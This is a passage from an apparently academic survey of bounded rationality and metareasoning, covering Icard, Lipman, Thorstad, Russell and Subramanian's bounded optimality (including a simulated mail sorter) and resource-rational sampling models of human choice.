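Icard's own solution is to end the hierarchy with a reflex, which takes little computation and isn't itself deliberation. Before each step, the reflex selects either "think" or "act". If it selects "act", the agent takes the option that looks best to her at that moment. If it selects "think", she takes up one question, which may be about the world, about options she has overlooked or about how to tackle an earlier question. Then the reflex operates again. She can go up as many levels as she likes without ever having to deliberate about whether to start deliberating.

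A driver speeding towards a fork in the road should not weigh up the two routes, or consult decision theory about whether to do so. Consulting the theory is itself deliberation, and because thinking takes time and effort, the best course is sometimes not to deliberate at all. Icard concludes that nobody can use the theory to settle every choice as it arises. The same is true of Good's principle. An observer can use it to judge the driver's choice, but the driver has no time to apply it herself.

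Using the reflex also has a cost. In the icy-road case, it would operate three times: before the check, after the check and before the report. The full plan is worth 1.10 more than always simulating, so it would remain better only if each use of the reflex cost less than about 0.37.

A reflex that takes little computation can still be a bad one. Icard suggests that it could respond to simple cues such as the size of the stakes and the time available, but he has not tested such an agent. He also leaves open how the agent picks a question once she has started to think, which is where Conitzer and Sandholm found the difficulty. He does show that the agent doesn't have to justify each use of the reflex by further thought. Whether the reflex is a good one to have is a question about her design or program, which her designer can answer in advance.

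### The limit of the whole hierarchy

In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, the economist Lipman (1991) instead let the hierarchy continue. Lipman imagines an agent who can take either 100 dollars or an amount that is 0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and 200 if it isn't. She understands the offer but doesn't know what the second amount is, so her options include ways of finding out, such as a calculation. She may not know how hard the calculation will be, so her options also include ways of choosing a calculation, such as buying a book of algorithms. Each new set of options brings new uncertainty, and that uncertainty adds new options for resolving it.

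Lipman looked for a fixed point, a set of options that already includes every available way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about the options in it. Collecting all the finite levels is not generally enough. A procedure could begin with a computation from level 1, continue with one from level 2, and carry on upwards without limit. Because it uses computations from every level, it doesn't belong to any of them. Lipman therefore added a level after all the finite ones, then another after that, and went on through the transfinite numbers, which mathematicians use to count beyond infinity. He proved that the set of options eventually stops growing, provided there is some limit, possibly infinite, on how many parts of the agent's uncertainty a single computation can draw on.

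The economist builds these levels to describe the agent's situation, and the agent doesn't have to work through them. She takes whichever option in the finished set looks best to her. This answers Savage's suspicion that a formal treatment would never end. It also shows that an economist can, without contradiction, describe someone as limited in what she can work out and as choosing the procedure she considers best.

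The result is much less useful as advice about how long to think. Lipman proves that a suitable set of options exists but gives no method for constructing it. He also takes the agent's perceptions as given, even if they are badly wrong. If the icy-road scientist mistakenly believed that every method would cost her 10, she would guess and forgo 4.85, and by Lipman's account she would have chosen optimally. He acknowledges that explaining where such perceptions come from is an important problem but leaves it open.

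The philosopher Thorstad objects in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022) that the higher the hierarchy goes, the less it resembles a problem that any limited agent faces. This objection matters less if the levels are only part of the economist's description, as Lipman intends, but then they can't guide the agent.

### Separate standards for acts and for deliberation

Thorstad proposes judging each level of decision separately. Someone saving for retirement has to decide how much to save, how to work that out and perhaps how to choose a method of working it out. At each level, the rational option is the one with the highest expected utility. The cost of thinking counts when she chooses a method, but not when an observer asks whether she saved the right amount. In Thorstad's view, people may face only the first few levels, because they can't deliberate at higher ones. Even if they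 could, the best choice at the twelfth level might be to do nothing.

If he is right, we don't need to solve all the levels together or use Lipman's infinite hierarchy. But a problem taken separately can still be too hard to solve in time, as the digging robot's may be. Thorstad answers that people often use feelings, such as a sense that an answer is wrong, to manage their thinking without analysing their own reasoning. This is similar to Icard's reflex, and how good the result is again depends on how reliable the feelings are.

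If deliberation and action are judged by separate standards, good deliberation can lead to a bad act. Thorstad's example is a traveller who books the first hotel room she finds that costs less than $150, is within five miles of her conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. This usually works well, but it can also make her reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and book a barely adequate one near the top of her price range. Suppose that a mistake like this loses her 10 units of value and happens in one search out of ten. A full comparison of the rooms would prevent it, but the effort would lose her 3 units every time. Since the comparison would save her only 1 unit on average, her method is rational by Good's standard, but this leaves open whether the booking was rational too.

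The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that when deliberation takes more effort than it is worth, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Good's two types of rationality remove the contradiction, because the booking fails the Type I standard but was made by a method that meets the Type II standard. That still leaves open which standard should apply to the booking.

Herbert Simon's answer was to call behaviour "procedurally rational" when it results from appropriate deliberation. On this view the booking is rational, and Good's principle is the only standard anyone needs. Thorstad thinks this view counts too many acts as rational. He cites a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Trusting quick answers may be a sensible general policy, and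 if it is, Simon's view makes it rational to bet on 10 cents. His view also makes the regress more serious. If an act is rational only because the agent deliberated rationally, and the deliberation is rational only because the agent chose it rationally, then nothing counts as rational unless the chain ends.

The philosopher Michael Slote would lower the standard and call the booking rational because the room is good enough. His view would also permit someone selling a house to turn down a higher price that involved no extra delay or risk, which Good's principle would not allow.

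Thorstad's own answer is that the traveller searched rationally and booked irrationally. On this view, Good's principle applies to her search, but a standard that ignores the cost of thinking applies to the booking. In his more serious example, a mother is so occupied with work and bills that she takes out a loan she can't repay, and her family loses its home. Thorstad thinks she deliberated rationally but her family could still blame her for the loan. The blame seems harsh if she had no better way to decide, and Thorstad holds that how people deliberate usually deserves at least as much emphasis as what they do.

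The probabilities used to judge the act affect how often the two standards conflict. Suppose Savage's bettor guesses 3 when the digit is 7. Her guess is a mistake under the usual axioms, but under her dynamic probabilities it is as rational as her decision not to compute, so there is no conflict. The hotel is a harder case, because the traveller could see the details of the better room. If she had already judged it to be better and still followed her rule, her booking was irrational even under dynamic probabilities. If she had never compared the two rooms, her booking didn't go against any judgment she had made, and whether she should have compared them depends on how much time and effort that would have taken.

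## Choosing the best program: a mail sorter and a chooser who draws samples

Someone who often books hotels can ask which booking rule would serve her best over the years, rather than whether each booking was rational. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian proposed the same change for machines, from judging each decision to judging the program that makes them. They objected that Type II rationality, as they read it, requires the best deliberation in each decision. Finding that deliberation can take more work than the decision itself, as in chess, so there may be no program that meets the standard every time.

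They therefore compare whole programs. Let M be a machine, L_M the set of programs it can run, and E the environments it may meet, each with a probability. V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of what happens in the world when M runs program l. An agent has bounded optimality if its program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L_M.

In words, the agent's program does at least as well in its environment as any other program its machine could run. Thinking time needs no separate penalty, because V already includes whatever happens while the program is computing. For example, a chess program that finds the perfect move after its time has run out loses the game.

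Some program always meets this standard. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has 2^26 bits, so it can hold at most 2^(2^26) different programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected score in tournament chess. Russell and Subramanian admit they can't say which one it is.

The machine's memory can also be limited, and the best program may then behave differently from an ideal agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If players without such limits know how many rounds they will play, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round. Abraham Neyman proved in 1985 that simple programs can reach an almost fully cooperative equilibrium, provided each has fewer internal states than a limit that grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

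### A machine that sorts letters

Russell and Subramanian worked out the best program for a simulated mail sorter. The machine reads the postcode on a letter and sends the letter to a bin. It must act when the next letter arrives, at a time that isn't known in advance. Its program is a list of reading procedures, each with a run time and a quality, which is the expected utility of following the procedure's recommendation. The machine runs the procedures in order, and when the next letter arrives, it follows the recommendation of the highest-quality procedure that has finished.

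Suppose there are three procedures. The fast one takes 2 seconds and has quality 0.2, the medium one takes 5 seconds and has quality 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds and has quality 0.7. If the deadline is known to be 6 seconds away, the best program runs the medium procedure alone, since it has the highest quality of the two that can finish in time. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the result's value by 0.05, the best program runs the slow procedure alone, for a net value of 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35.

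A list of several procedures becomes useful when the deadline is uncertain. If the procedures run in order of increasing quality, each one adds its improvement over the one before, multiplied by the chance that the deadline has not yet arrived when it finishes. Let the deadline fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds with equal probability:

- The medium procedure alone is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
- The slow procedure alone is worth 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.
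- The fast procedure followed by the medium one is worth 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.25.

Here, running the fast procedure first helps when the deadline comes early, but it delays the medium procedure, which cancels the gain. If the fast procedure took 1 second instead of 2, the pair would be worth 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.30, more than any procedure alone.

With many procedures, the designer can't try every list. Russell and Subramanian proved that some best list always runs in order of increasing quality, which still leaves 2^n candidates for n procedures. Their method fills in a table instead. For each procedure i and finishing time t, it records the value of the best list that ends with i at time t:

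S(i, t) = max over k of [S(k, t − t_i) + (q_i − q_k) × (1 − P(t))].

Here k is the procedure just before i (or none), t_i is the run time of i, q_i and q_k are the qualities of i and k, and P(t) is the probability that the deadline has arrived by t. Each entry builds on earlier ones, so the designer never examines the same partial list twice. For 40 procedures with run times of 1 to 40 seconds, this takes on the order of a million steps, while there are about a trillion possible lists.

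The simulated sorter had 40 neural networks with those run times. A network that ran for t seconds read the postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), or 59 per cent after one second and 99 per cent after five. A correct delivery scored 1 and a wrong one 0. If the next letter arrived before any network had finished, the machine put the current letter in a reject bin. Russell and Subramanian compared the best list with the best single network and with two rules of thumb. One rule picked the network likely to finish in time for 50 per cent of letters, and the other used 90 per cent.

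Utility per second was highest at about six letters a minute, where the best list did about 7 per cent better than the best single network. The gain came from running a short network first, so that the machine rejected fewer letters. The 50 per cent rule matched the best single network when letters came at most two seconds apart but did far worse when they came more than five seconds apart. Another test kept the average gap at 20 seconds but changed how much the gaps varied. The best list's performance hardly changed, but its advantage over the best single network grew as the gaps became less regular.

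A 7 per cent gain without a faster machine is useful, though it depends on the assumed accuracy curve. The list is also optimal only among lists of these 40 networks. A program that chose a network to suit each letter's handwriting might do better, but the architecture doesn't allow one.

The designer also needs to know the quality of each procedure. Russell and Subramanian show that learning this from examples makes the resulting program only slightly worse. If each learned procedure is within 0.02 of the best one with the same run time, and each estimate of quality is within 0.01 of the truth, the program falls short of the best by at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04.

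The sorter faces no regress, because it runs its list without first calculating whether the list is worth running. But V leaves out the designer's effort, just as the scores in Icard's simulation left out the effort of choosing his thresholds.

### A program for any deadline

Finding the very best program is usually too hard, and a slightly different machine may need a different one. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality, which ignores constant factors in speed, as computer scientists do when they compare algorithms. A program l has it if there are constants k and n₀ such that

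V\*(l, kM, n) ≥ V\*(l′, M, n), for every program l′ and every n > n₀.

V\* is a program's worst result in environments of complexity n, and kM is a machine k times as fast as M. So l may be inefficient, but running it on kM makes up for that. This guarantee is strong if k is 4, but of little practical use if k is a million.

Under the weaker standard, a single program can serve for every deadline. The designer finds the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and runs them one after another. Suppose the deadline turns out to be 5 seconds. The program for 8 seconds is at least as good as the best one for 5, and it finishes after at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds. A machine four times as fast finishes it within 3.75 seconds, before the deadline. The same argument works for any other deadline, so a machine four times as fast is enough to make up for not knowing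 the deadline.

With the three procedures above, the universal program runs nothing for the 1-second deadline, the fast procedure for 2 seconds, the fast one again for 4, and the slow one for 8. On the original machine, the slow procedure would finish after 11 seconds, too late for any deadline between 0 and 10. The universal program is therefore worth 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the best list. On the faster machine it is worth about 0.55, but a list designed for that machine and that range of deadlines would reach about 0.58. The universal program also beat the tailored lists in the mail-sorting simulation, with higher throughput and accuracy at every arrival rate, but it again had the faster machine.

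The universal program needs a signal to stop. In the mail sorter, the arrival of the next letter is that signal. If time instead has a fixed cost, the designer must set the level of quality at which the program stops. The program then satisfices, as Simon's decision-makers do, but the designer has calculated its threshold from the cost of time.

Similar results are harder to prove for larger systems. In *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021) consider tools that choose a learning algorithm and its settings for a dataset. One of these tools, ML-Plan, decides when to stop looking for new candidates and start retesting the best ones. Hüllermeier and colleagues doubt that existing tools make such choices in a provably optimal way.

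### Did Good mean only single decisions?

Russell and Subramanian acknowledge in a footnote that Good may have meant the design of an agent. They chose the narrower reading because his discussions seemed to be about finding the right deliberation for each decision. But Good's 1977 paper on computer chess also has a formula for the worth of a whole program:

worth = Σ_x p(x) × max(0, best available u − c).

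Here p(x) is the probability that task x will arise, u is the utility of an answer of a given accuracy, and c is the cost of producing that answer. The zero applies to tasks that are better skipped.

Suppose a program faces a common task with probability 0.8 and a rare one with probability 0.2. For program A, a rough answer to the common task is worth 5, minus 1 for the thinking it takes, and an exact answer is worth 6, minus 4. On the rare task, a rough answer is worth 3, minus 5, and an exact answer is worth 10, minus 12. A's best net results are 4 on the common task and 0 on the rare one, which it gets by not answering, so A is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. If program B nets 3 on the common task and 5 on the rare one, it is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4 and is the better program, although it does worse on the common task.

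Good did evaluate programs across a range of tasks, which the narrower reading leaves out. But the objection still applies to part of his formula, which assumes that the program picks the best accuracy for each task and that picking it requires no computation. If program A always worked out the exact answer, it would gain 2 on the common task and lose 2 on the rare one, so its actual value would be 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. Bounded optimality uses this figure because V depends on what the program actually does. Under bounded optimality, the designer also looks for the best program the machine can run, whereas Good only gave a way to value a program she already has.

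### Deciding from a single sample

Psychologists have applied the same idea to people. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, describe resource rationality as the best use of limited computational resources. For a single decision, the resource-rational procedure is

h\* = argmax (expected utility of the result − expected cost of using h), over all procedures h that the brain can carry out.

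The cost includes the time and attention that h takes from other decisions. The brain's basic operations might include counting and recalling memories, but not applying Bayes' theorem. Lieder and Griffiths don't think people solve this equation. They believe evolution, learning and childhood development have already produced good procedures for most decisions, much as the designer finds the sorter's list before any letters arrive.

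One of their examples concerns how many possibilities a person should consider before choosing. Researchers had asked people to predict, for instance, how long a cake would bake in total if it had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The answers were distributed roughly like real baking times. The group seemed to know the whole distribution, though each person seemed to answer from only one or two samples of it. Some psychologists concluded that such people were hardly Bayesian reasoners. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) asked whether using so few samples might be the best policy when each sample takes time.

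Suppose a chooser wins 100 if she picks the right one of two options, and one option is right with probability 0.7. If she knew this probability, she would always pick that option and win 70 on average. But she can only imagine possible outcomes one at a time, each favouring that option with probability 0.7, and then pick the option that most of them favour. If most of the imagined outcomes favour the likelier option with probability q, she is right with probability 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q).

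| Samples | q | Expected prize | Net at 2 per sample | Net at 1 per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guess) | 0.500 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 58.0 | 56.0 | 57.0 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 61.4 | 55.4 | 58.4 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 58.5 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 65.0 | 51.0 | 58.0 |

She should draw one sample if each costs 2, and five if each costs 1. Two samples are no better than one, because if they disagree she has to guess.

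The expected prize has to be what she will really win on average, and not what she expects after sampling. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, gives a shorter rule, which chooses the computation c that maximizes

max_a E_c[u] − cost(c),

where E_c[u] is the expected utility of act a according to the probabilities that the computation produces. If she treated a single sample as proof, she would expect to win 100 after drawing it, and the rule would greatly overvalue that sample. The formula in Lieder and Griffiths avoids this error because it uses the actual result.

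In reality she wouldn't know that the probability was 0.7, so she would need a policy that works across many decisions. Vul and colleagues treated every probability between 0.5 and 1 as equally likely. Under that assumption, she would be right half the time by guessing, two thirds of the time with one sample, 70 per cent of the time with three samples, and 75 per cent of the time with full knowledge. The first sample provides two thirds of the possible improvement over guessing.

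Vul and colleagues then calculated the reward per unit of time. Suppose carrying out a choice takes one second, each correct choice pays a dollar and wrong ones cost nothing. In 100 seconds, a person who guesses can make 100 choices and earn about 50 dollars. If she spends another second on a sample each time, she can make only 50 choices and must get every one right to earn as much. By the averages above, sampling becomes worthwhile only when acting takes more than three times as long as drawing a sample. They found that if a wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains, a single sample is best until acting takes about ten times as long as drawing a sample.

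The result also held for chooser models that could stop as soon as the evidence was clear, which used about as many samples on average as those with a number fixed in advance. With up to 32 options, one sample was still best over a wide range of costs, although the best number rose as high as 75 when the cost per sample was very low. For a given cost, the best number grew with the logarithm of the number of options, which matches a well-known pattern in people's response times.

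Vul and colleagues also looked at whether people use more samples when more is at stake. They reanalysed 25 earlier experiments in which participants repeatedly chose between two options. For each experiment, they calculated how much more a participant could earn by always choosing the likelier option than by choosing each option as often as it paid off. They then estimated the number of samples participants used from how often they chose the likelier option. The estimated number of samples tended to be higher in experiments where the possible extra earnings were larger, with a correlation of 0.61 on logarithmic scales (95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81).

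This supports the prediction that people think harder when it matters more. It doesn't show that they draw the best number of samples, since nobody observed the samples directly and the experiments differed in other ways. Lieder and Griffiths also cite evidence that people aren't exactly optimal. When people judge which way most of a set of moving dots is going, they gather more evidence before answering than would earn them the most points per second.

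### Can a choice of costs make anything rational?

In the example above, a researcher who sees someone draw one sample can explain it by assuming that each sample costs her 2. If she draws five, he can assume that each costs 1. He can also assume that her brain can carry out only certain procedures. If he allows only procedures with one sample, drawing one is optimal whenever it beats the remaining alternatives. With enough freedom over both assumptions, he could make almost any behaviour look resource-rational.

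Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs raise this problem in a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article. They point out that explanations of decisions tend to assume limited time, while explanations of memory, attention, reasoning and language each assume a different limit. They fear this leads to stories made up to fit each result. They propose instead using one kind of limit everywhere, the amount of information a mental system can carry. For example, they treat visual memory as a message that a person sends to her future self through a channel of limited capacity. If the capacity is low, she may remember that a boy was eating an apple but forget finer details.

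Lieder and Griffiths reply that a limit on information can't replace every other limit, because someone may have a good representation of a problem and still lack the time to work on it. They deny that researchers can assume any limits they like, because the method requires researchers to test an assumed limit or have independent evidence for it. They also allow a researcher who has made a reasonable attempt to describe people's limits to stop revising the model and conclude that people fall short of resource rationality. But they agree that the field needs a more principled way to identify those limits.

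They also reply that assuming people are optimal can help researchers work out people's limits. This may be a useful way to form a hypothesis, but behaviour used to infer those limits can't then serve as evidence that people are optimal.

A better test is to estimate the cost in one task and use it to predict behaviour in another. If the chooser draws one sample for a prize of 100, and this is her best policy, each sample must cost her between about 1.7 and 8. If the prize rises to 1,000 and the cost per sample stays the same, she should draw at least five. If she still draws only one, the researcher could keep his explanation by claiming that her cost per sample had risen too, but he would need separate evidence for that.
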